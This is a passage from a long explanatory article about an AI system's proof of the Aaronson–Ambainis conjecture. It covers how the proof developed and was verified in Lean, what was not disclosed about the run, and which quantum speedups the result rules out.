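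The table uses the names from the earlier sections. Results that the system proved together share a number.

| Statement or method | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-influence inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Integrating over all thresholds | 2 | 6 |
| Antipodal inequality | 3 | 1 |
| All-pairs inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Antipodal routing lemma | 6 | 3 |
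| Averaging over light variables | 7 | 7 |

The antipodal inequality is the all-pairs inequality restricted to opposite corners of the cube. The determinant inequality limits the total length of the routes from those corners back to yes-inputs.

In the finished paper, the antipodal routing lemma implies the determinant inequality, which implies the antipodal inequality, then the all-pairs inequality and finally the certificate-influence inequality. The system proposed these five statements in almost exactly the reverse order. It seems to have started with the inequality it wanted and then looked for simpler statements that would imply it.

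The system proved the statements in the opposite order, starting with the determinant and antipodal inequalities. On the third day, it proved the remaining three together and produced the first complete proof of the conjecture.

The system proved the determinant inequality before the antipodal routing lemma, although the finished paper presents them in the opposite order. Its original proof of the inequality therefore probably didn't depend on the lemma. The shorter proof by Huffstutler and colleagues never constructs a permutation, which shows that the inequality can be proved without the lemma.

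PSI gives no date for the run. Aaronson wrote on 8 November that the company had told him about the proof several weeks earlier and asked him to keep it secret, so the system had probably found it by October.

### From exponent 22 to exponent 7

The first complete proof gave a much weaker bound than the published one. Converted to polynomials with values between 0 and 1, it guarantees a variable with influence at least

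Var[p]⁸/(128π¹²d¹²).

The random-threshold argument in Blanc and colleagues' exposition gives the same powers of variance and degree as the first proof. The constants are also close. With PSI's bound on the cost of certificates, the argument gives 125, compared with 128 in the first proof. The first proof therefore very likely used a single threshold too, even though the system had already proposed integrating over all thresholds.

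To write this bound in the form (Var[p]/d)^C, we have to absorb the constant, about 8.5 · 10⁻⁹, into the exponent. The variance is at most 1/4, so each extra power of the variance lowers the bound by a factor of at least 4. Making up for the constant takes 14 extra powers, which added to the existing 8 give C = 22.

PSI then asked the system to use the proof's intermediate results to work on related open problems. While doing this, the system also improved the theorem. It lowered the exponent to 11 by integrating over all thresholds, and to 7 by averaging over light variables and using a bound on the sum of the mean absolute changes.

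The improvements make a large difference to the classical simulation. The table applies the formula from the section on quantum algorithms to each exponent. The third column is for a quantum algorithm that makes 10 queries, with ε = δ = 0.1.

| Version | Exponent | Limit on classical queries | Effect of doubling the quantum queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complete proof | 22 | 7 · 10¹⁰³ | about 8.4 million times more |
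| All thresholds | 11 | 1.7 · 10⁵³ | 4,096 times more |
| Averaging over light variables | 7 | 6.6 · 10³⁴ | 256 times more |

All three limits are polynomial in the number of quantum queries. The conjecture allows any fixed exponent, so the proof from the third day already settled it.

### What did people do?

Turturean writes in the paper that AI models produced its mathematical statements. On the day of the announcement, Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, called the result an AI-assisted proof. That phrase understates the AI's role because it implies that a mathematician got help with parts of the argument.

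Most of the human work PSI describes came before and after the search for a proof. Turturean chose the conjecture and built the harness. Once the system had a proof, PSI gave it further problems, which led to the better exponents. Turturean also prompted a non-public Anthropic model to write a first draft of the paper from the results. He then reviewed and edited the draft, and he takes responsibility for its correctness.

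Aaronson later referred PSI to Blanc and colleagues, outside researchers who read the proof, sent comments and wrote their own exposition, with some help from Anthropic's public models. Neither PSI nor Anthropic paid them.

It is harder to tell how much mathematical guidance the system had at the start. Turturean says he "scoped the problem", which could mean that he gave the system only the statement of the conjecture, or that he also collected relevant papers and suggested a strategy.

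The difference matters because Lovett and Zhang had already published a plan for deriving the conjecture from fractional certificates. A prompt that pointed to their paper would have saved the system a large part of the search. According to the appendix, the model introduced Reimer's work and the dual inequality. The appendix doesn't explain how Lovett and Zhang's plan became part of the run, or whether the system had information that their conjectured inequality was false when it proposed the certificate-influence inequality as a replacement.

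### What PSI has not disclosed

The third day is the only measure of effort that PSI gives, and the total effort can't be calculated from it without the number of instances. Ten instances running for three days would add up to a month of work, and a thousand to more than eight years.

The cost is also uncertain, because PSI hasn't published how many tokens (word fragments) the system used or what it paid for them. At Fable 5.2's launch price of $40 per million output tokens, the ones a model produces, a billion would cost $40,000, but the model may not have been Fable 5.2.

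PSI also doesn't report whether earlier runs failed. The paper's phrase "the run that produced the proof" could refer to the first attempt or a much later one. PSI doesn't report how the system did on the other open problems it received afterwards, either. The proof shows that the system can solve a problem of this difficulty, but without those results we can't tell how often it succeeds.

Aaronson writes that he doesn't know what role the harness played compared to the model. PSI could test this by giving the conjecture to the same model without the harness, or by running the harness with a weaker model, and repeating each attempt several times. The models couldn't have access to the published proof. The paper reports no such comparison, so Anthropic's model could deserve almost all the credit, or the harness could have been essential for keeping a search of several days on track.

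### How original is the proof?

The proof relies heavily on earlier work, much of which PSI names. The most recent paper that PSI credits with inspiring steps of the proof is by Agarwal and Ben-David and became public in October 2024. The proof's tools are elementary. It needs little more than linear algebra with polynomials, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Markov's inequality for polynomials, a standard fact about convex sets and some simple integrals.

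| Part of the proof | Already known | Added in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials have cheap fractional certificates | The full bound, up to a better constant (Agarwal and Ben-David) | A self-contained proof by the same method |
| Moving between a polynomial and yes-or-no functions | The plan of using thresholds (Lovett and Zhang) | Integrating over all thresholds |
| Cheap certificates imply an influential variable | A version that uses the largest cost (from the OSSS inequality) | A version that averages the reciprocals of the costs |
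| Reducing all pairs of inputs to opposite corners | The whole method (Reimer; Kahn and colleagues) | Its use for fractional certificates |
| Matching yes-inputs with each other | A matching that respects the faces (Reimer) | A limit on the errors at each position, with a new proof by determinants |

Two of these additions go well beyond recombining known results. One is the certificate-influence inequality. Blanc and colleagues write that, as far as they know, it was new even for ordinary certificates.

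The other is the antipodal routing lemma. Without the faces, the lemma has a short proof that resembles a standard proof of the Poincaré inequality, but Blanc and colleagues know of no similar argument that also handles the faces. They say the determinant argument is entirely different from every proof of the Poincaré inequality they know. They also find the stronger form of the Poincaré inequality that follows from the lemma interesting in its own right.

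Blanc and colleagues stress that each step extends ideas in the literature. In a comment that PSI published with the announcement, they wrote that everything comes together "in a rather magical way". Much of the achievement was choosing which ideas to combine, because several had been developed for other problems.

Huffstutler and colleagues' work also suggests that the certificate-influence inequality was the hardest part to find. Their own approach lacked only this inequality, and they had a complete proof four days after PSI's announcement.

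## How do we know the proof is correct?

The proof assistant Lean accepted a formal version of PSI's proof, and four outside researchers understood it well enough to write their own account. Lean rules out mistakes in the steps of the argument. People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean code is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and that the consequences for quantum computers follow from it.

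### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing both mathematics and software. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A mathematical Lean file contains definitions, such as that of a variable's influence, and theorems, each with a statement and a proof. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

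Almost any theorem needs too many of these basic steps for a person to write out, so authors write short commands that search for the steps. Increasingly, an AI model writes the commands. A small program called the kernel then checks every step the search finds against a fixed set of rules. Lecture notes from MIT call everything outside the kernel "untrusted search", because the kernel rejects the result if the search makes a mistake. For the same reason, the steps of a proof need no extra trust if an AI wrote them.

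Most formal proofs build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions that any proof can cite. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is in Mathlib, for example, and so is the rule for the determinant of a product, which the antipodal routing lemma needs. Results that are not in the library need a new formal proof, even if they were published years ago. A complete formalization of PSI's proof therefore has to include a formal proof of the bound on the cost of fractional certificates, which Agarwal and Ben-David had already proved on paper.

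### What PSI formalized

PSI formalized the proofs of the paper's main theorem, Theorem 1.1, and of Corollary 1.2, which restates it in the form that Aaronson and Ambainis used. Theorem 1.1 writes bits as −1 and 1 and lets the polynomial range from −1 to 1. It guarantees a variable with influence at least

√15/(500π⁴) · Var^(5/2)/d⁶.

Converting to values between 0 and 1 divides the variance by 4, so the constant in Corollary 1.2 is larger by a factor of 4^(5/2) = 32.

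Lean checked all three successive versions of the result, with exponents 22, 11 and 7. The later versions needed their own checks because they use new arguments, which could have introduced mistakes.

The code is in a public GitHub repository that also contains the paper. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, recommends asking four questions about a repository like this, especially if an AI wrote the code. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it use only the standard axioms? Does a second kernel accept it?

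### Does the formal statement match the conjecture?

The kernel checks that a proof proves its statement, but it can't check that the statement expresses what the author meant. The Xena Project gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It still compiles, since only a proof of it would fail.

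Mismatches also occur in serious work. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Some of this code proves only intermediate results.

PSI's Corollary 1.2 covers the whole conjecture. In words, it says:

> If a polynomial in n real variables has degree at most d, has values between 0 and 1 at every string of n bits, and has positive variance, then n and d are at least 1, and some variable has influence at least (variance/d)⁷.

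The original conjecture uses a lower bound ε on the variance, while the corollary uses the variance itself. This makes no difference, because the guaranteed influence grows with the variance. The conjecture also doesn't specify the exponent, which the corollary gives as 7.

Small changes to this statement would make it worthless or wrong:

- **Bounded at all real inputs.** A polynomial that stays between 0 and 1 for all real numbers, and not just for bits, must be constant. No polynomial would then meet the conditions, so the theorem would be true but empty.
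- **An exponent that depends on the polynomial.** Every non-constant polynomial has some variable with positive influence. Since variance/d is at most 1/4, a large enough exponent always pushes the bound below that influence. The fixed exponent 7 excludes this trivial version.
- **Division by zero.** In Lean, any number divided by 0 is 0. For d = 0 the bound would be 0, which every influence satisfies. The corollary concludes that d is at least 1, so this case can't arise.
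- **Rounded fractions.** Lean can read the exponent 5/2 as a division of whole numbers, which rounds down to 2. Nobody has proved a bound with the square of the variance, so the proof would fail to compile.

The first three mistakes are the dangerous ones because Lean would accept a proof despite them. A person has to look for them by reading the statement and the definitions it uses.

The formal statement of this conjecture is quick to check because it involves only polynomials, strings of bits, averages over finitely many strings, and bit flips. Other recent formalizations are much harder to judge. The Xena Project reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib.

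### Gaps, axioms and builds

An author can postpone part of a Lean proof by writing "sorry" in its place, and the file will still compile, with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which the kernel accepts without proof. Either would allow a "proof" of the conjecture that assumes the hardest lemma.

Both are easy to detect, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and gaps show up in the list too. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses up to three axioms:

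- Two statements that imply each other are equal.
- When we group objects into classes, related objects give the same class.
- We can choose an element from any collection that isn't empty.

A theorem about real numbers will normally use all three. Anything else in the list needs an explanation.

The list doesn't show whether the theorem itself has unreasonable conditions. Slides from a course at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, recommend checking whether anything can satisfy a theorem's conditions. The polynomial x₁ satisfies those of Corollary 1.2.

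Very large projects can be difficult to compile. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the Xena Project post's author ran out of memory trying to compile it. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. PSI's proof should be far easier to compile, because it uses elementary tools and takes about 60 pages on paper.

A build also has to use the right version of Lean. The website Artificial Wasteland checked 26 of its own Lean files against the four questions and reported the results in *The Footprint Moved*. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest release. The list of axioms had changed for eight theorems, although nobody had edited the files. The most common problem was again a mismatch between words and code, with thirteen descriptions on the site claiming more than the files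 proved.

To check a proof without reading all of its code, someone can put the theorem's statement in a separate short file that depends only on Mathlib. A tool called Comparator then checks that the long proof proves exactly this statement. In *Updates*, gasstationmanager, who develops a registry for AI-made proofs, recommends this arrangement and asks human experts to sign off on the short files.

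### Could the kernel be wrong?

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The argument was invalid and exploited a missing check in the kernel. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because Lean's other checks would have caught the problem before it reached the kernel.

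The usual protection is to recheck a proof with a second kernel written by other people. In this case the second kernel, nanoda, also accepted the false proof, because of a different bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers and writes that he knows of no case where one caught an error the main kernel had missed.

De Moura replies that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs at once. The nanoda bug had also been fixed about a week earlier, and the proof passed only an outdated copy of nanoda. The episode is therefore a better reason to keep the checkers up to date than to stop using them.

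Lean has since made rechecking easier. One command now runs a proof through four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its rules cannot lead to a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Mathematicians used it in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as its creator, Joachim Breitner, describes in *Riemann con leche* (2026). He has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

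A kernel bug is unlikely to explain PSI's result. A proof that exploits a bug contains a step that makes no mathematical sense, and people working through the argument on paper would get stuck there.

### The quantum consequences

The formalization stops at the result about polynomials, and Corollary 1.2 doesn't mention quantum computers. The connection to quantum computers depends on Beals and colleagues' theorem about quantum algorithms and polynomials, and on Aaronson and Ambainis's classical simulation. PSI relies on the published proofs of both.

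The calculation of the explicit limit on classical queries is in PSI's paper but is not one of the two results that the company lists as formalized. Further consequences, for random oracles and for bits that are 1 with a probability other than 1/2, also depend on other researchers' theorems.

Neither of these results is a likely source of error. Both have short proofs, and researchers have used the first result since 1998. Early versions of the second proof contained an error, but Corollary 1.2 uses the squared-change definition of influence that fixed it.

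### The human readers

Jim Halverson audited his own team's proof, so his audit is less independent than a reading by outsiders. The paper's acknowledgements don't specify what he examined or which parts of the Lean code Phiala Shanahan commented on.

The most informative human check is the exposition by Guy Blanc (MIT) and Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan (Stanford), dated 10 November 2026. In August they had proved the simulation conjecture for quantum algorithms with few rounds, so they knew the problem well. PSI shared the proof with them before the announcement, and they worked to understand it, then wrote it up in their own way.

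Their text contains full proofs of the antipodal routing lemma, the certificate-influence inequality and the conjecture itself. It proves the conjecture with weaker exponents than PSI's 5/2 and 6, so it doesn't depend on the more delicate arguments behind those exponents. For those, it only refers to PSI's paper.

| Part of the result | Lean proof by PSI | Exposition by Blanc and colleagues | Earlier published proof |
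|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree polynomials have cheap fractional certificates | Included | Cited | Agarwal and Ben-David |
| Certificate-influence inequality | Included | Proved | None |
| The conjecture, with some fixed exponent | Included | Proved | None |
| Exponents 5/2 and 6 | Included | Cited | None |
| Quantum algorithms give polynomials of degree at most 2T | Not included | Cited | Beals and colleagues |
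| Classical simulation on most inputs | Not included | Outlined | Aaronson and Ambainis |

Blanc and colleagues were unpaid, but they used Anthropic's public models, which are related to the model that found the proof and might overlook the same mistake. This makes their reading a little less independent. The Lean kernel doesn't have this problem, because it applies the same rules no matter which model wrote the proof.

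Lean is also more reliable than people at finding a single bad step in a long argument. For example, a formalization of the withdrawn 2019 proof would have failed at the flawed lemma that Aaronson missed.

Human readers can test a result against what they already know, which the kernel doesn't do. Blanc and colleagues compare the certificate-influence inequality with familiar examples, such as the tribes function. Comparisons like these could expose a wrong definition of influence in the Lean code. Aaronson cited both the Lean certificate and the experts' reading as reasons he believed the proof before he had understood it himself.

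The short proof by Huffstutler and colleagues provides further evidence. It uses the same determinants as PSI, but an error in PSI's bound on fractional certificates or in its matching of yes-inputs would not affect the short proof.

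## Which quantum speedups does the theorem rule out, and which does it leave untouched?

The theorem rules out superpolynomial quantum speedups (those that grow faster than any fixed power) in the number of queries needed to answer yes-or-no questions on most uniformly random inputs. It doesn't affect Shor's factoring algorithm, Grover's search algorithm or the simulation of molecules. Even on random data, a quantum computer can still have an exponential advantage on problems whose answer is more than a yes or no.

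### Yes-or-no questions about random data

The sixth-power limit of Beals and colleagues applies only to quantum algorithms that are reliable on every input. Aaronson and Ambainis used their conjecture to derive a version that allows for unreliability on some inputs. Suppose a yes-or-no question has an answer for every n-bit string, and a quantum algorithm with T queries answers it reliably on all but a fraction ε of the strings. Then, for any δ > 0, some classical algorithm answers correctly on all but a fraction ε + δ of the strings, using a number of queries polynomial in T and 1/δ. PSI lists this among the results that no longer depend on a conjecture.

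For questions with a promise, the theorem allows an exponential speedup only if the permitted inputs are rare. Let c be the fraction of all strings that satisfy the promise. By the bound of Huffstutler and colleagues, a classical algorithm can be right on 90% of these strings using on the order of T⁶/c² queries. If every such algorithm needs at least 2^T queries, then c is at most on the order of T³/2^(T/2). Ignoring the constant factor, this upper bound is about 10⁻⁹ for T = 100 and 6 · 10⁻²⁴ for T = 200.

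A quantum speedup can be small even when very few inputs satisfy the promise. In the collision problem, the input is a list of N numbers in which every number appears exactly twice, and the task is to find two equal entries. A random list almost never has this property. *How Much Structure Is Needed for Huge Quantum Speedups?* (Aaronson, 2022) explains that a classical algorithm still needs only about √N queries, while the best quantum algorithm needs about N^(1/3). The other half of Aaronson and Ambainis's 2014 paper covers yes-or-no problems of this kind, whose answer stays the same when we reorder the list and relabel the numbers. For these problems, the classical number of queries is at most about the seventh power of the quantum number. André Chailloux later reduced the exponent from seven to three.

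### Biased inputs

A uniformly random string of 1,000 bits contains about 500 ones. Strings with exactly 100 ones make up about 6 · 10⁻¹⁶² of the total, so a classical simulation could fail on every one of them and still work on almost all inputs. The theorem for uniformly random strings therefore doesn't directly apply to data in which ones are uncommon.

The September 2026 paper by Girish and colleagues fills this gap. It considers two other ways to choose the input, for any fixed p between 0 and 1:

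- Each bit is independently 1 with probability p.
- The input is a uniformly random string among those with exactly pn ones, rounded down.

The paper shows that if polynomial classical simulation is possible for uniformly random inputs, it is also possible for both of these, with the error averaged over the new distribution. The same equivalence holds for the conjecture about influential variables. PSI's theorem covers the uniform case, so all the other cases hold too.

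The reduction is easiest to see for independent bits with p = 1/4. The AND of two fair bits is 1 with probability 1/4, so we can replace each biased bit with a pair of fair ones. This turns a quantum algorithm for biased data into one for fair data that makes a few times as many queries, and the theorem provides a classical simulation of the new algorithm.

To run that simulation on real biased data, we generate the fair bits as needed. When the simulation needs a bit from pair i, we read xᵢ. If xᵢ is 1, the pair must be 11. If xᵢ is 0, we pick 00, 01 or 10 at random. The generated bits have exactly the distribution of fair coin flips, so the simulation works as well as before.

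Strings with a fixed number of 1s require a separate argument because their bits aren't independent. The number of 1s in a biased random string is usually within order √n of the required number, so we can correct it by flipping about √n randomly chosen bits. Girish and colleagues prove that if each bit changes with probability at most γ, a quantum algorithm's probability of answering yes changes by at most 4T√γ on average. Here γ is about 1/√n, so the change is at most of order T/n^(1/4). This is tiny unless n is at most a fixed power of T, in which case a classical algorithm can read the whole input with a number of queries polynomial in T.

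No such result can hold for every distribution. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the input is a table from Simon's problem or a uniformly random string. A quantum algorithm can then tell which it is with exponentially fewer queries than any classical algorithm.

### Shor, Simon and other rare patterns

In the original version of Simon's problem, the input is the table of a function on n-bit strings that takes the same value on two different strings exactly when they differ by a hidden shift. The task is to find the shift. Simon's algorithm needs on the order of n queries, while every classical algorithm needs about 2^(n/2).

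Such tables are rare. For n = 10, a table has 1,024 entries of 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰ possible shifts, and once we know the shift, 512 of the entries determine the rest. Therefore at most 2⁵¹³⁰ of the 2¹⁰²⁴⁰ possible tables qualify, a fraction of at most 2⁻⁵¹¹⁰.

Periodic sequences are rare for the same reason, since the first period determines the rest. Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding the period of the sequence 1, a, a², a³, …, where each term is the remainder after division by N. This sequence is periodic by construction, so the algorithm never receives random data.

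A classical computer can read all the bits of a 2,048-bit number in 2,048 steps. Factoring the number is hard because of the computation that follows, which the query model doesn't count. Nobody has proved that classical computers can't factor quickly, and the new theorem has no bearing on whether they can.

Some problems with exponential speedups have inputs that look much more random. In Forrelation, the task is to tell whether a yes-or-no function g is close to the Fourier transform of another, f, or unrelated to it. A quantum algorithm needs one query, while classical algorithms need about 2^(n/2). In the unrelated case, f and g are uniformly random. But related pairs are so rare that a classical algorithm can always answer "unrelated" and be right on nearly every random input, so the speedup doesn't conflict with the theorem.

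Aaronson's survey also describes a maze made of two large binary trees, with a random cycle joining their leaves. A quantum algorithm gets from one root to the other in polynomial time. A classical algorithm that can look up only the neighbours of each point it visits takes exponential time. Again, only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs describe such a maze.

### Grover's search

Grover's algorithm uses about √N queries to decide whether a list of N bits contains a 1, while a classical algorithm needs about N. The theorem excludes only superpolynomial speedups, so it allows this quadratic one.

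Searching a uniformly random list for a 1 is trivial, because about half of its entries are 1s. But no theorem could rule out all quantum speedups on random inputs, because some problems still allow a quadratic one. An example is the tribes function, which divides the input bits into groups called tribes and outputs 1 if at least one tribe is all 1s. With 2²⁰ tribes of 20 bits each, about 63% of random inputs contain such a tribe. A classical algorithm that is right on 90% of inputs has to look at roughly three quarters of the tribes. Grover's algorithm needs about √(2²⁰) = 1,024 rounds of search, each with a few dozen queries to check a tribe.

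The practical value of such speedups is uncertain. In 2022 Aaronson expected that quadratic speedups would take a very long time to outweigh the overhead of quantum error correction, if they ever did. The outlook for exponential speedups was much better.

### Physics, chemistry and sampling

Quantum computers were originally proposed for simulating quantum physics and chemistry, and Aaronson writes in his survey that this is probably still the best prospect for an economically useful application. The input describes a molecule or material and is short enough for any computer to read in full, so the difficulty, as with factoring, is in the computation. Aaronson and Ambainis explicitly excluded such problems from their 2014 claim that quantum speedups need structure.

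The theorem doesn't apply to sampling experiments either. In 2019, Google ran random circuits on a 53-qubit chip. Each run produced a 53-bit string, and the aim was for strings to appear with roughly the probabilities that quantum mechanics predicts for the circuit. The circuit is fully known in advance, so there is nothing to query, and the output is a random string instead of a yes or no.

### An exponential speedup on random data

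In *Verifiable Quantum Advantage without Structure* (April 2022), Yamakawa and Zhandry gave a problem about uniformly random data that quantum computers can solve with exponentially fewer queries than classical computers need. It is a search problem, where the task is to find an object with certain properties. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly on a classical computer.

The problem uses an error-correcting code, which is a set of permitted sequences called codewords. Each codeword consists of n symbols from an exponentially large alphabet, and each of the n positions has a random function that assigns 0 or 1 to every symbol. *Quantum Communication Advantage in TFNP* (2024) describes the task as finding a codeword whose symbols all get the value 0.

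Without the code, this would be easy: about half of the symbols at each position have the value 0, so we could try a few and keep one that works. The code rules out this method because the resulting sequence would almost certainly not be a codeword.

The classical lower bound depends on a property called list recovery. After a classical algorithm has made polynomially many queries, it knows the values of only a few symbols at each position. Yamakawa and Zhandry choose a code in which at most 2^(n^c) codewords consist entirely of such symbols, for some constant c below 1. Each of them is a solution with probability 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 400 and c = 1/2, there are at most 2²⁰ candidates, so the chance that any of them is a solution is at most 2⁻³⁸⁰. (The actual proof also handles algorithms that choose their queries one at a time.)

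The quantum algorithm produces a superposition of all the solutions and measures it. It starts from two superpositions that are easy to prepare separately: one of all codewords, and one of all sequences whose symbols have the value 0. A solution is a sequence that appears in both, so the algorithm needs to multiply the amplitudes of the two. It does this indirectly:

1. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to both superpositions. The first becomes a superposition of the codewords c of another code, called the dual code. The second becomes a superposition of sequences e in which about half of the symbols are 0.
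2. Add them to get c + e. The Fourier transform turns multiplication into this kind of addition.
3. Erase the separate records of c and e, which would otherwise spoil the interference. This is possible because c + e is a codeword with errors in about half of its positions, and a decoding procedure can usually recover c and e from it.
4. Reverse the Fourier transform and measure. The result is a nearly uniformly random solution.

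Running a decoder on a superposition requires an error-corrected quantum computer. In his survey, Aaronson judges the algorithm at least as complicated as Shor's. To run it in practice, one would replace the random functions with a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-2. The problem's difficulty for classical computers would then be a plausible assumption instead of a theorem.

### Why the two results are compatible

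The obvious way to turn the search problem into a yes-or-no question is to ask whether a solution exists, and this doesn't contradict the theorem. The code has far more than 2ⁿ codewords, so nearly every choice of random functions has many solutions, and a classical algorithm can answer yes without making any queries.

We could instead ask for the solution one bit at a time. This would work if there were only one solution, because each bit would have a definite value and the quantum algorithm would answer each question reliably. By the theorem, a classical algorithm could do the same on most inputs and so recover the whole solution.

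When a problem has many solutions, the quantum algorithm can return a different one on each run. The first bit of its output may be 1 in half of the runs. The theorem lets a classical algorithm estimate this probability for each bit. These estimates don't help it find a codeword, because bits chosen separately may come from different solutions, and such a mix generally isn't a codeword.

The same argument gives a way to certify randomness. If a device solves the problem with few queries, its answers must be unpredictable, since otherwise a classical algorithm could copy them. Yamakawa and Zhandry used this to design a protocol in which a user with an ordinary computer gets a codeword from a quantum device, checks that it is a solution and extracts random bits from it. The bits are truly random even if the device's manufacturer is dishonest. Their security proof assumed the simulation conjecture,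 which is now proved, so the protocol is secure without that assumption as long as the functions are truly random.

### "The dream of quantum supremacy"

Soon after PSI's announcement, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wrote on X that the proof meant "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Quantum supremacy is the ability of a quantum computer to do something that no classical computer can do in a reasonable time. Ashley Montanaro, who had proved a special case of the conjecture in 2012, also used X to point out misconceptions about the result.

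Aaronson replied on his blog that the theorem rules out only one type of quantum supremacy, for yes-or-no problems relative to random oracles, and that he and Ambainis had already conjectured that this type did not exist. He pointed to Shor's algorithm, the simulation of physics and chemistry, and the Yamakawa–Zhandry problem as speedups that the theorem does not rule out. He also called Domingos's post intellectually dishonest, arguing that Domingos knew the truth or could easily have found it.

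Aaronson is clearly right on the substance. The first claims of quantum supremacy were based on sampling experiments, and the theorem doesn't cover sampling. It would have been correct to claim, more modestly, that quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions about typical unstructured data with exponentially fewer queries than classical ones. Few researchers had expected that they could.

### Four complexity classes

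The theorem also affects what researchers can prove about the running time of quantum computers. Complexity theorists group problems into classes according to the resources needed to solve them. Four classes matter here, and all of them contain yes-or-no problems:

- **P:** a classical computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the question.
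- **BPP:** the same, but the computer may make random choices and be wrong with probability up to 1/3.
- **BQP:** a quantum computer can solve the problem in polynomial time, with the same limit on errors.
- **P^#P:** a classical computer can solve the problem in polynomial time if it can call a subroutine that counts solutions, such as the number of ways to seat guests under given rules.

P^#P contains BQP, because the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a sum of exponentially many terms, which the counting subroutine can add up. A proof that BQP is larger than P would therefore also prove P ≠ P^#P, a weaker statement that nobody has proved. P ≠ P^#P would also follow from P ≠ NP, since P^#P contains NP. As of 25 November 2026, P ≠ NP was still open, although Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he now felt a proof was "not far".

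### Adding a random oracle

When a separation is too hard to prove directly, researchers often study it relative to an oracle, a source of data that all algorithms may query. In the 1990s, Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani constructed an oracle relative to which BPP and BQP differ. Lance Fortnow and John Rogers asked in 1998 whether they also differ relative to a random oracle, which has no built-in pattern.

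If BPP and BQP differ when there is no oracle, they also differ relative to a random oracle. Most researchers believe the first claim, so they expect the second to hold too. The hard part is proving the second without first proving the first. Yamakawa and Zhandry proved a random-oracle separation of this kind for search problems in 2022.

Assuming their conjecture, Aaronson and Ambainis proved that if P = P^#P, then relative to a random oracle, a classical computer can solve every yes-or-no problem in BQP in polynomial time on all but a vanishing fraction of inputs. Proving that some BQP problem is classically hard on a larger fraction of inputs relative to a random oracle would therefore be very difficult, because it would also prove P ≠ P^#P.

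The oracle now takes the place of the random input, and a separate string x of n bits specifies the question. For a fixed x, the quantum computer's probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the oracle's bits. There can be exponentially many of these bits in n, but the polynomial's degree is only polynomial in n, because a quantum computer running in polynomial time can make only polynomially many queries. The classical computer can therefore estimate the probability by reading one influential bit after another.

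The classical computer also has to work out quickly which bit to read next, which means finding the influences of a polynomial with exponentially many terms. It can do this by counting, which takes polynomial time if P = P^#P.

Aaronson and Ambainis set the accuracy so that, for each question x of length n, the estimate fails for less than a fraction 1/n³ of all oracles. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it fails on more than a fraction 1/n of the questions of length n is then below 1/n². These probabilities have a finite sum over all n, so with probability 1 over the choice of oracle, the estimate fails on more than a fraction 1/n of the questions at only finitely many lengths. The classical algorithm can store the answers for those lengths.

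### A stronger barrier

In August 2026, Blanc and colleagues showed that, if the conjecture holds, a random-oracle separation of this kind would imply PromiseBPP ≠ PromiseBQP, a much stronger conclusion than P ≠ P^#P. These classes are like BPP and BQP, except that an algorithm only has to be right on inputs that satisfy a promise. So the separation would show that quantum computers are faster than classical ones even without an oracle, at least for promise problems.

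Blanc and colleagues' simulation uses query weights instead of influences, as in their work on algorithms with few rounds. A quantum computer can estimate the large weights by running the algorithm and measuring which position it is about to read, so estimating them doesn't require the ability to count. If PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP, a classical computer can estimate them too. The proof uses promise classes because it needs a complete problem, one to which every other problem in the class reduces. PromiseBQP has such a problem, but Blanc and colleagues note that none is known for BQP.

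A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove P ≠ P^#P, so the first barrier would no longer block a random-oracle separation. The second barrier would remain, because P ≠ NP isn't known to imply that quantum computers are faster than classical ones.

PSI's theorem removes the assumption from both results. The table shows what is now known relative to a random oracle.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If P = P^#P, classical computers can solve BQP problems on most questions | Proved |
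| If PromiseBPP = PromiseBQP, classical computers can solve PromiseBQP problems on most questions | Proved |
| PromiseBPP and PromiseBQP differ if and only if they differ in the ordinary world | Follows from a stronger conjecture of Blanc and colleagues |
| BPP and BQP differ (the question of Fortnow and Rogers) | Open |

### What Fortnow and Rogers's question still asks

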